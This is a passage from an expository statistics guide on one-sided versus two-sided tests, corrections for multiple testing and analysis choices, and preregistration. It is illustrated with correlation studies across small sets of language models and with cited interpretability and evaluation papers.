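The adjusted correlation of 0.36 in the example is not significant at the 5% level in either test: the two-sided p-value is 0.13 and the one-sided p-value is 0.065. If the correlation were 0.42, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.07 and the one-sided p-value about 0.04, so the researchers could claim an association only if they had planned a one-sided test.

### The two null hypotheses

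The null hypothesis of a two-sided test is that the true adjusted correlation is zero, so strong estimates in either direction count against it. In a one-sided test for a positive correlation, the null hypothesis is that the true adjusted correlation is zero or negative, so only positive estimates count against it.

"Zero or negative" covers many values, and the probability of an estimate of 0.36 or more differs for each. It is 6.5% if the true correlation is zero but only about 1% if it is −0.2. Analysts calculate the p-value at zero because that gives the highest probability. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whichever of these values is true.

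If X and Y are unrelated after adjustment, chance produces positive and negative estimates of the same size equally often. The two-sided p-value adds the probability of an estimate of 0.36 or more to the probability of −0.36 or less, and each is 0.065. The one-sided p-value includes only the first probability, so it is half as large. If the estimate had been −0.36, the one-sided p-value would have been 1 − 0.065, or 0.935. A stronger negative correlation would have brought it closer to 1, so the researchers could never have used this test to claim a negative correlation.

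A test can be one-sided even when nobody has predicted a direction. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in 24 language models, measures how much a model's treatment of requests differs between languages as the range from the highest-scoring language to the lowest. Only an unusually large range is evidence of a difference, so the permutation test is one-sided, although nobody predicted which languages would score highest. The study uses two-sided tests for correlations between two orderings of the models, because these could be positive or negative.

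### What a one-sided test gains and costs

In the example, the adjusted correlation must reach 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but only 0.39 in a one-sided test. The table shows how often each test would detect a true correlation and get its direction right.

| True adjusted correlation | Two-sided test | One-sided test for a positive correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 24% | 0% |
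| 0.2 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.36 | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 87% |

If the true correlation is 0.36, a one-sided test needs about 48 models for 80% power and a two-sided test needs about 59. The one-sided test's lower threshold for significance also makes significant estimates slightly less exaggerated. When the true correlation is 0.3, significant estimates average about 0.51 in the one-sided test and 0.56 in the two-sided test.

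The extra power of a one-sided 5% test comes entirely from its lower threshold, which equals that of a two-sided test at the 10% level. If X and Y are unrelated, a two-sided 5% test leads to a false claim of a positive correlation 2.5% of the time, and a one-sided test does so 5% of the time. Both tests have an overall error rate of 5%, but a team that would only have claimed a positive correlation doubles its chance of claiming one wrongly by using the one-sided test.

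In the earlier example of 200 studies like this one, the true adjusted correlation is 0.3 in half of them and zero in the rest. One-sided tests would produce about 34 correct claims of a positive correlation and 5 false ones. Two-sided tests would produce about 24 correct claims and 2 or 3 false ones, because half of their 5 false positives would be negative correlations. The share of false claims is about 13% with one-sided tests and 10% with two-sided tests. Researchers who use one-sided tests should know about this increase, though many would accept it in return for ten more real effects.

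### The case for one-sided tests

In the blog post *One-sided tests: Efficient and Underused*, Lakens (2016) recommends a one-sided test whenever researchers have a directional prediction and calculate a p-value. At 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 79% of the sample that a two-sided test needs.

Lakens also argues that the test should match the prediction. A one-sided test is appropriate when a result in the opposite direction would not support the hypothesis, even if such a result is possible. Lakens gives the example of a lecturer who wants to know whether weekly quizzes improve exam grades. The lecturer won't use the quizzes if they have no effect or lower grades, so doesn't need to tell those two outcomes apart.

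In *Misalignment Between Research Hypotheses and Statistical Hypotheses*, Lawler and Zimmermann describe the same mismatch in medicine, where researchers often predict a direction but test a non-directional hypothesis. They conclude that such mismatches are a real threat to evidence-based medicine, partly because the ways of compensating for them can reduce statistical power.

Lakens argues that a team that has already collected all the data it can should use a one-sided test to increase its power. This applies well to a study of twenty models, because the researchers can't easily find more. Some critics object that one-sided tests provide weaker evidence, but Lakens replies that this is true only because researchers use them to justify smaller samples.

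Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues for one-sided tests only when researchers have clearly preregistered them. Such tests have the same false-positive rate as two-sided tests and more power if the researcher predicted the right direction. Hales considers them especially suitable for applied questions, replications of known effects, and situations where an effect in the unexpected direction would be meaningless.

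A commenter on Lakens's post pointed out that the doubled risk of falsely claiming a positive effect matters in the quiz example. If quizzes do nothing, a lecturer who relies on a one-sided test will adopt them 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a two-sided test.

### When the opposite result would be a discovery

Critics of one-sided tests mostly worry about large effects in the direction opposite to the one predicted. In *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010) want researchers who use a one-sided test to explain why they are more interested in one direction, and why they would treat a large effect in the other direction the same as a non-significant effect in the predicted direction. Ruxton and Neuhäuser found 17 ecology articles from 2008 that used one-sided tests, and only one gave an adequate justification.

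Hurlbert and Lombardi are stricter. In the 1989 and 2005 volumes of two journals, they found one-sided tests in more than 24% of articles in *Animal Behaviour* and more than 13% in *Oecologia*. In their judgement, none of these hundreds of tests was justifiable. They mainly blame statistics textbooks, most of which give poor advice on the subject.

The example would probably fail Ruxton and Neuhäuser's requirement. If models with more of the internal signal X showed less of the behaviour Y, X would be just as useful for predicting Y, and the researchers would want to report that result. A test of whether a new filter reduces harmful answers comes closer to meeting the requirement, because a developer would reject the filter whether it increased harmful answers or had no effect.

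A one-sided test can miss an effect in the unexpected direction. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable language models tended to make worse forecasts on one set of tasks. Across 28 models, the correlation between capability and forecasting performance was −0.51, and it strengthened to −0.76 after adjustment for the models' providers. By the standard formula, −0.51 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. A one-sided test of what most people would expect, that more capable models forecast better, would have given a p-value of about 0.997, and the study's main finding would have counted as a null result.

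Lakens would reply that researchers can still report the size and direction of the unexpected result, and even a Bayes factor, but they need new data to test the new hypothesis. This works well if new data are easy to collect. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) preregistered a test of whether a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could identify the path the model would not choose. The probe got 2.0% of 293 test pairs right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Sion reported that the prediction had failed, and did not present the reverse as a finding. Further analysis showed that the task was flawed, because knowing the chosen path could reveal the other one by elimination. Sion then built new matched tasks that ruled this out.

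But a team that has already tested most of the suitable models can't draw another 28 to test a surprising correlation.

Sometimes the thing being studied changes before anyone can repeat the experiment. In a 2025 randomised trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, 16 experienced software developers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts expected even larger savings. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) found that the tools made the developers 19% slower. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that in METR's follow-up later in 2025, the nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, though METR warned about how they were selected. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so the follow-up couldn't show whether the earlier slowdown was real.

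Lakens's advice to wait for new data is therefore reasonable for experiments on prompts or tasks, but it can be very hard to follow when the units are models or when the technology changes quickly. In those cases, researchers who would care about an opposite result should plan a test that can detect it.

When an effect is strong, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test is unimportant. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. In a pilot study, naming an object made a model more likely to use the same word for the next one. One might expect the opposite, because children tend to assume that an object has only one name. Cacioli then preregistered one-sided tests in the direction of the pilot. These tests could not have established an effect in the children's direction, which would have been a discovery.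 But in each of the nine combinations of model size and training length, at least 85 of 100 comparisons went in the pilot's direction, and two-sided tests, which would have doubled the p-values, would have led to the same conclusions.

### Peters's reply to Lakens

Peters answered Lakens with a technical objection and a practical one in *Why one-sided tests in psychology are practically indefensible*. The technical one is that a one-sided test changes the null hypothesis from "no effect" to "no effect or any effect in the opposite direction". The usual calculation assumes an effect of exactly zero, so Peters suspects that a one-sided test needs a different, skewed distribution.

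It doesn't, because a true effect of zero already gives the highest p-value. Peters invited readers to point out such mistakes.

The practical objection is stronger. Psychologists often work with small samples and report many p-values without correction, so a single study proves little. Peters thinks statisticians should hesitate to give advice that makes significance easier to reach. The objection applies equally to experiments with twenty models.

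Peters also links to *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox*, in which Etz presents a puzzle about evidence, largely adapted from a book by the statistician Richard Royall. Suppose the adjusted correlation is 0.42. At the 5% level, the one-sided test rejects the hypothesis that the true correlation is zero or negative, but the two-sided test doesn't reject the hypothesis that it is exactly zero. Yet ruling out "zero or negative" also rules out zero. If a lower p-value always meant stronger evidence, the data would be stronger evidence against "zero or negative" than against zero alone, which makes no sense.

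Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test can halve the p-value without changing the data. Advocates of error control can accept this, because they treat the two tests as rules that limit different kinds of error. But it is a problem for anyone who reads a p-value as a measure of the evidence in the data.

### Choosing the direction after seeing the data

If X and Y are unrelated, the adjusted correlation among twenty models will be above 0.39 in 5% of experiments and below −0.39 in another 5%. Researchers who look at the sign of the estimate and then run a one-sided test in that direction will get a significant result in both cases, so their false positive rate is 10%. The rate is also 10% if they run a two-sided test first and switch to a one-sided test only when the first isn't significant, because any correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 will be significant in at least one of the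 two tests.

Bell (2016), in *Tales of significance*, describes a switch from a two-sided to a one-sided test in a biology experiment. The researchers thought a chemical might change the proportion of male offspring in a species of fly, but didn't predict whether it would rise or fall. A two-sided test wasn't significant. They then ran a one-sided test for an increase, got a p-value below 0.05, and concluded that the chemical affects the sex ratio. Bell objects that they had no directional hypothesis to begin with and shouldn't have changed the test after seeing the result.

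Hurlbert and Lombardi ask why a researcher would risk rejection by a journal with a p-value of 0.08, when pretending afterwards to have predicted the effect's direction would turn it into 0.04. METR's trial could have offered a similar opportunity. Its own interval for the slowdown excluded zero, but *Counting the Bandages* found that with only 16 developers, one small-sample method gives an interval that just includes zero. A one-sided test for a slowdown could make that result significant, but the developers and experts had all predicted a speedup.

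Readers therefore have good reason to distrust a one-sided p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 if the researchers didn't register the direction. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST* notes that suspicion is greatest when a result is significant in a one-sided but not a two-sided test.

Many papers don't say whether their tests were one-sided or two-sided. *One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research* (Pillemer, 1991) found that articles in education and psychology rarely did. The study of 21 multilingual models described earlier labels some p-values as one-sided when they match two-sided tests. Cacioli's paper has a smaller omission. For another hypothesis, it compares five pairs of scores in each combination of size and training length with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences, but it doesn't say whether the test was one-sided. It must have been,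 because the paper reports a p-value of 0.0312 in all nine cases. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/32 (0.03125) in a one-sided test and 0.0625 in a two-sided test, so none of the nine results would have been significant in a two-sided test.

### Compromises

The simplest compromise is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. It allows claims in only one direction, but its threshold in that direction is the same as in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Researchers who use it avoid the criticism that they made significance easier to reach, but they gain no power.

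Researchers can also divide the 5% unequally between the two directions. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, Rice and Gaines (1994) proposed a threshold of 4% in the predicted direction and 1% in the other, to deal with large effects in the unanticipated direction. In a follow-up post, Lakens recommends this to people who care more about one direction but don't want to ignore the other. In *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, Leventhal (1999) notes that a test with unequal tails can have almost as much power as a one-sided test.

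For twenty models and one control, the options compare as follows:

| Test | Positive claim requires | Negative claim requires | Power if the true correlation is 0.36 | Models for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided, 5% | 0.39 | not possible | 45% | 48 |
| Unequal tails, 4% and 1% | 0.41 | −0.53 | 40% | 51 |
| Two-sided, 5% | 0.46 | −0.46 | 33% | 59 |
| One-sided, 2.5% | 0.46 | not possible | 33% | 59 |

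Splitting the significance level unequally between the two tails would suit the example well. The researchers would keep more than half of the power gained from a one-sided test and could still report a strong negative correlation as significant. They would have to register the split beforehand, since otherwise they could choose whichever split made their result significant.

#### Two one-sided tests

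Most people who run a two-sided test go on to claim a direction. Strictly speaking, a significant result only shows that the correlation isn't zero, not whether it is positive or negative. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, argues that the p-value should match the claim. He recommends that researchers who claim a positive correlation halve the two-sided p-value and describe their analysis as two one-sided tests. If they claim only that X and Y are correlated, they should leave the p-value unchanged.

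Running a one-sided test in each direction is uncontroversial if each test has a threshold of 2.5%, because researchers then make the same claims as with a two-sided test at 5%. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), a study of language models, interprets its two-sided tests as pairs of one-sided tests.

But Rubin also argues that researchers can use a 5% threshold in each direction, as long as they treat the two directional hypotheses as separate questions. Each claim then depends on a single test. AFNI's *Sidenote on sidedness*, a handout for users of brain-imaging software, warns that running two one-sided tests without correction always inflates the false positive rate. This is right if the true correlation is exactly zero, because one of the two tests will then be significant 10% of the time.

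The statisticians Lyle Jones and John Tukey defended the same thresholds as Rubin, but for a different reason. *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (2017) explains that they considered a true value of exactly zero impossible. If the true correlation is even slightly positive, the only false claim is that it is negative, and the chance of making that claim is below 5%.

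Their argument is sound if the only error that matters is getting the direction wrong. But accepting it would let Bell's fly researchers claim an increase in males after all, and has the same effect as raising the two-sided threshold from 5% to 10%. A team that uses this approach should say so, because most readers will assume the stricter standard.

#### Above, below or no decision

In *Three-Decision Methods*, Rice and Krakauer (2023) reformulate the test as a choice between asserting that the true correlation is above zero, asserting that it is below zero, and making no decision. They assume that the correlation is never exactly zero, so the analyst never has to accept a null hypothesis.

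A correct assertion about the direction has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and making no decision has a loss of α/2, or 0.025 for a 5% test. A Bayesian analyst who minimises expected loss therefore asserts a direction only if the probability of the opposite direction is below 2.5%. In the example, the uniform prior gave odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of a positive correlation, so the probability of a negative one is about 8%, and the analyst makes no decision.

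These losses also show when a test isn't worth running. An analyst who ignores the data and never decides has a loss of 0.025 every time. A test does worse than this on average if more than 2.5% of its assertions have the wrong direction. For a standard two-sided test at 5%, this happens when power is below 12%, and Rice and Krakauer call such tests futile. With twenty models and one control, the test is futile if the true adjusted correlation is between zero and about 0.19. Rice and Krakauer suggest that a study might count as worthwhile if it reduces the average loss to a fifth of what never deciding gives. This takes about 80% power, or a true correlation of about 0.60 in the example.

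In this framework, removing one of the two assertions gives a one-sided test. Rice and Krakauer think researchers should almost always keep both.

The three-decision rule works only if the test can distinguish the two directions. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) gives Venkatraman's test as a counterexample. This test compares two ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. It can show that the curves differ but not which classifier is better overall. Of 46 articles that applied it to real data, 32 took a significant result as evidence that one classifier was better. In the paper's simulation of two curves that cross and have nearly equal areas beneath them, the test was significant and pointed to the wrong classifier 44% of the time. The usual test of a rank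 correlation doesn't have this problem, because it divides its errors equally between positive and negative claims.

### Where most parties agree

As Gillibert and colleagues note, both sides agree that researchers should draw conclusions about direction. Most of them could also accept a one-sided test under these conditions:

- The researchers register the direction, the threshold and the test before they see the data.
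- The prediction comes from a theory, a pilot study or earlier results, and not from the data that will test it.
- An effect in the opposite direction would lead to the same action as no effect. Lakens doesn't require this, but it fits the quiz example and the applied questions for which Hales recommends one-sided tests.
- If the result is in the opposite direction, the researchers describe it and don't run a second test on the same data to make it significant.
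- The paper states which test it used and gives the exact p-value, so that readers can double it if they prefer a two-sided test.

The paper should also include the ordinary 95% interval and explain why it may seem to contradict the test. A one-sided test at 5% corresponds to a 90% interval (−0.03 to 0.66 in the example), so a result can be significant even when the 95% interval includes zero.

In the blog post *One-tailed or two-tailed?*, Andrew Gelman calls the two-sided p-value more standard but finds it hard to take a strong stand, given all the other problems with p-values. The example supports his view, because a one-sided test lowers the significance threshold from 0.46 to 0.39, while noise in the measure of capability could account for the whole adjusted correlation of 0.36.

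## How many tests and analysis choices to correct for

The one-sided p-value of 0.065 in the example is valid only if the researchers would have tested this signal in this way whatever the data looked like. Suppose they had instead tried five independent signals, none of them related to the behaviour, and reported the one with the lowest p-value. Each signal has a 93.5% chance of a p-value above 0.065, so all five have a 0.935<sup>5</sup>, or 71%, chance of staying above it. In the other 29% of such experiments, at least one unrelated signal has a p-value of 0.065 or lower. With ten signals the figure is 49%, and with twenty it is 74%.

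Researchers can correct for multiple tests by requiring lower p-values. To do so, they have to choose a family, the set of tests whose error rate they control jointly. The calculations are easy, but statisticians have argued for decades about what belongs in a family.

### Three corrections

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family of tests. For four independent tests at the 5% level, it is 19% when no real effects exist, as *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* notes. The Bonferroni correction keeps the rate at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with four tests a p-value must be 0.0125 or lower to be significant. Multiplying each p-value by four and keeping the 5% threshold gives the same result. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the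 sum of their separate chances. This holds even when the tests are related, but Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when they are closely related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 5% divided by the number of tests, m.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 5%/(m − 1), the one after that with 5%/(m − 2), and so on.
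4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That one and all higher ones are not significant.

The thresholds get easier, but the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. Suppose three of four null hypotheses are true. At most one test can come before the first of these three in the order, so the first of the three faces a threshold of at most 5%/3. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the three p-values to fall below 5%/3, which happens at most 5% of the time.

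The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give the kth lowest a threshold of 5% × k/m.
3. Find the highest p-value that is at or below its own threshold.
4. Count it and every lower p-value as significant, including any that missed their own thresholds.

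This suits a team that screens hundreds of signals for follow-up and can accept that about one finding in twenty is false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* tests whether each of four metrics of sharing between languages predicts transfer, and calculates a p-value for each by shuffling within model families. These four p-values show how the methods differ.

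| Metric | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILO | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| λ | 0.056 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| ANC | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| CKA | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Holm's method multiplies the sorted p-values by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies them by 4, 2, 4/3 and 1. If the four tests form one family, ILO narrowly misses significance under every method, because its p-value of 0.014 is above 0.0125. With 10,000 random shuffles, that p-value has a standard error of about 0.001, so a new set of shuffles could conceivably make ILO significant.

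If the p-value for λ had been 0.02, both λ and ILO would have been significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.02 is below the second threshold of 0.025. Only ILO would still have been significant under Holm's method.

Holmström and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to a different set of tests, the 20 correlations between the four metrics and the five separate tasks. ILO and ANC were significant after correction on all five tasks, λ on two and CKA on none. But correcting for the number of tests doesn't account for related models, so ANC could pass all five of its tests and still fail clearly when the shuffling stayed within families.

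### What belongs in a family of tests

One view is that researchers should correct for everything they tried, reported or not. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's defence of this view before arguing against it. Someone who searches through 20 independent true null hypotheses will find at least one significant result 64% of the time. Mayo treats the search as part of the test and argues that when a search is this likely to produce a significant result by chance, the finding has hardly been tested.

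Critics reply that correcting for "everything" has no natural limit and could include every test in a researcher's career. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers that the choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of sample size. A study's main tests are a sensible family to correct for, because readers usually care about that investigation.

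The number of tests to correct for is harder to determine when a team has no plan, because the team would have tried a different number if the data had been different. Frane and Rubin both acknowledge that the number is unknown in this case, but they draw different conclusions.

Rubin thinks the correction should depend on the claim:

| Claim about five signals | Evidence required | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
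| Signal 3 goes with Y | Test 3 is significant | None |
| At least one signal goes with Y | Any test is significant | For five tests |
| All five signals go with Y | Every test is significant | None |

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers often correct as if they were claiming that at least one of several effects exists, but then make claims only about individual effects, which wastes power. It is uncontroversial that a claim needs no correction if it requires every test to pass, because adding required tests can't make a false claim more likely. This applies to the multilingual study, which required ILO to pass checks for model size, model family and task.

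The dispute is about the first kind. Rubin argues that a corrected set of tests supports only the joint claim that at least one null hypothesis is false. Frane answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that it is true of a single overall test, but that Bonferroni's correction limits errors for each individual claim, whichever of the other null hypotheses are true. Frane is right, and the same is true of Holm's method.

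Rubin also argues that searching for a significant result doesn't change the error rate of the test that found it. If officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the one positive result, that test is as accurate as if it had been the only one. This is correct, but if all 20 athletes are clean and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the officials will accuse at least one of them 64% of the time. To judge the announcement, people need to know that 19 other athletes were tested.

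Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias a broader conclusion, but suggests that null results from low-powered tests may count as no evidence either way. With twenty models, each null result is still weak evidence against a correlation. Suppose that the tests are independent and that the five signals either all have a true adjusted correlation of 0.3 with Y or all have a true adjusted correlation of zero. A two-sided test is significant 24% of the time if the correlations are 0.3 and 5% of the time if they are zero, so one significant result favours 0.3 by 4.8 to 1. Each non-significant result favours zero by 0.95 to 0.76, or 1.25 to 1. Four non-significant results reduce the 4.8 to about 2, so a team that leaves them out makes its evidence look more than twice as strong as it is.

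The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected all such corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He pointed out that the chance of rejecting any particular true null hypothesis is 5% whether a researcher tests one or a billion. Corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also thought corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything until proved otherwise, which contradicts empirical research's assumption that nature follows regular laws.

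Frane replies that two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the error rate, so the problem can arise even when not everything is due to chance. Rothman is partly right that real associations are common in language models, because many measures rise with capability, but this also means that a significant correlation is easy to find and may not be informative.

Rothman's point about missed effects is more serious in a study of twenty models. The table shows what a Bonferroni correction does to a two-sided test of the adjusted correlation:

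| Tests in the family | Correlation needed | Power if the true correlation is 0.36 | Power if it is 0.6 | True correlation needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 33% | 79% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 14% | 58% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 6% | 40% | 0.75 |

Frane responds that researchers should get power from larger samples or, if they can't, make no claims until a better study confirms the trend. With five tests and a true correlation of 0.36, 80% power would require about 86 models, so in practice following this advice often means making no claim.

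Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reject both extremes. They think Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives do so much more harm than missed effects that a power of a few percent is acceptable. They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and pull each estimate towards the others. If the true correlations of many such signals were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 on Fisher's z scale, the estimate of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.15. With only five signals, though, the researchers could hardly estimate that spread from their own data.

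I would count every test that could have led the researchers to make the same kind of claim. If they would have reported whichever of five signals was significant, I would correct for five tests, which raises the p-value from 0.065 to 0.33 under Bonferroni. The multilingual study recommends one of its four metrics, but it might have recommended another if that one had passed, so I would correct its within-family tests for four. After that correction, the result for ILO is suggestive but not established.

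Researchers can sometimes avoid the loss of power by fixing the order of their tests in advance. In the example, they could plan to test the unadjusted correlation first, and the adjusted one only if the first is significant. Both tests can then use the full 5% threshold, because a false positive on the second is possible only if the first is significant. The unadjusted correlation would be significant (p = 0.012), but the adjusted one would not.

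### Choices that never appear as tests

A paper may report a single test that depended on many analysis choices. The researchers in the example could measure X at any of four layers, summarise it in two ways, include or exclude base models, use Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, and adjust for parameter count or a benchmark score, which makes 64 possible analyses. The p-value can be misleading even if they run only one of them. If they drop a model because it looks odd on a plot, for example, they still run one test, but they would have run a different one if the data had been different.

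These analyses share most of their data, so their results tend to agree and the error rate rises more slowly than with independent tests. If the test statistics of two analyses correlate at 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive is about 7%, compared with nearly 10% for independent tests. With 64 analyses, that chance is much higher.

*The LALA Benchmark* shows how much can depend on such choices. It compares parameter count with four measures of its 17 models' answers:

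| Measure | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0.56 (p = 0.019) | 0.68 (p = 0.003) |
| Answers with full credit | 0.70 (p = 0.002) | 0.67 (p = 0.003) |
| Answers with partial credit | −0.13 (p > 0.6) | 0.04 (p > 0.6) |
| Answers with no credit | −0.44 (p = 0.080) | −0.69 (p = 0.002) |

For answers with no credit, Spearman's ρ is clearly significant and Pearson's r is not. One likely reason is the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model, an outlier in size that scored near the bottom.

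The choice of models matters even more. The study had to estimate the sizes of three proprietary models, which also had the highest scores. Without those three, none of the correlations with size is significant at the 5% level. A Holm correction for the eight tests in the table would not have revealed this, since four of them survive it. The result without them doesn't prove that size is irrelevant, because with 14 models a correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be significant. The benchmark's abstract emphasises the lack of association with partial credit, but the paper reports both sets of results, so readers can see that the same data could have supported the headline that larger models score higher.

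Searching through layers and directions inside a model creates many more opportunities for false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they didn't correct for the number of brain regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. The untrained network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some combinations of layer and direction were significant at the 5% level. With 12 layers and ten directions, about six of the 120 combinations would be significant by chance alone.

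The paper deliberately applies no correction and states that Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg would probably remove these results. A second result, which is harder to dismiss, is that a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because even random weights pass on some information about the words. Researchers can address this by comparing a trained network with randomised versions of itself as well as with chance. In the example, they could compute X from randomly weighted copies of the twenty models. If that version of X correlated with Y just as strongly, X would probably reflect the models' size or architecture rather than anything they had learned.

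Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much analysis choices affect claims about circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. The study tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale crossed seven kinds of choice, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

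Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim was that there was a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common was that there was a small one in the late layers. The choice of scoring metric had the most influence, but even pairs that used the same metric disagreed 59% of the time.

The 73% partly reflects differences in circuit size, which depends on the threshold for including a connection. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were in, 27% of pairs disagreed. That is a fairer measure of how often analysts would contradict each other, and it is still high. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the circuits Mahale compared were not arbitrary.

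Mahale studied one model and one task, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability in three models and three tasks. Resampling the data, rewording prompts or altering the method's settings changed the circuits.

### Preregistration

Researchers can remove most of this freedom by registering their choices before they see the results. For the example, a useful plan would specify the layer and definition of X, the prompts that measure Y, the rule for excluding models, the coefficient, the control, the direction of the test and the family of tests. A plan consisting only of "We will test whether X correlates with Y" would leave all 64 analyses open.

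Mahale's study is a good example to follow. The plan set numerical thresholds for each prediction, and Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run. A log recorded every later deviation and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result.

Preregistered tests still need correction. Frane finds no scientific basis for exempting planned tests, as many textbooks do, and five planned tests of useless signals produce as many false positives as five unplanned ones. Preregistration also doesn't guarantee that every analysis is disclosed. Rubin notes that a researcher could try two departures from the plan and report only the one that worked. Studies of public models have a further weakness, because the researchers may already know many of the models' scores when they write the plan.

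A registered analysis can also be a poor one. Mahale predicted that claims about circuits would differ more often than the circuits' answers to individual test items, and the registered test confirmed this by a wide margin. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the difference fell short of the registered threshold at six of ten sizes and was negative at five. Mahale reported both results. Researchers can still run a better analysis than the one they registered, as long as they label it as unplanned.

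### Showing every reasonable analysis

If several analyses are equally defensible, researchers can run all of them and show every result. In the example, they would compute all 64 correlations, sort them, and mark which choices produced each one. If nearly all fell between 0.30 and 0.40, readers would know that the reported 0.36 didn't depend on a lucky choice. If they ran from −0.10 to 0.36, the reported 0.36 would be the most favourable of the 64.

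Researchers also choose which analyses count as reasonable. A team could hide a real association among dozens of bad analyses, or leave out the ones that contradict it. For example, the straight-line control for capability in the earlier study of shared mistakes fitted badly and shouldn't count as much as the others. Failed analyses can also change the balance of those that remain. In Mahale's study, more than half the combinations gave no usable circuit, and one scoring metric accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%.

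The 64 correlations come from the same twenty models, so they shouldn't be treated as 64 separate pieces of evidence. Mahale calculates no p-values across analyses for a similar reason. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats the analyses as a family of tests and corrects the lowest p-value among them. In a permutation version, researchers shuffle the data, run all 64 analyses on the shuffled data, and record the lowest p-value. They repeat this thousands of times, and the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose lowest p-value is at or below the lowest from the real data.

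This is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for how closely the analyses agree. With two analyses whose test statistics correlate at 0.9, a lowest p-value of 0.05 becomes about 0.07, compared with 0.10 under Bonferroni. The method mainly protects against claiming an effect when none of the analyses has a real one. That is usually enough here because the analyses all test versions of one loosely worded hypothesis, and if that hypothesis is true, picking the wrong version does little harm. In the example, the shuffles would have to preserve the relationship between Y and size and keep model families together, as in the permutation tests described earlier.

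## What a result just short of significance can support

Suppose the researchers in the example had planned a single test, so no correction applies. The adjusted correlation is 0.36, with a p-value of 0.13 (two-sided) or 0.065 (one-sided). Of the claims colleagues might make about this result, only the claim that its direction is right has much support, and less than the p-value suggests. There is little support for saying that the result is trending towards significance, that there is no effect, that model size explains the association, or that a well-powered study has confirmed the null hypothesis.

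### "It is trending towards significance"

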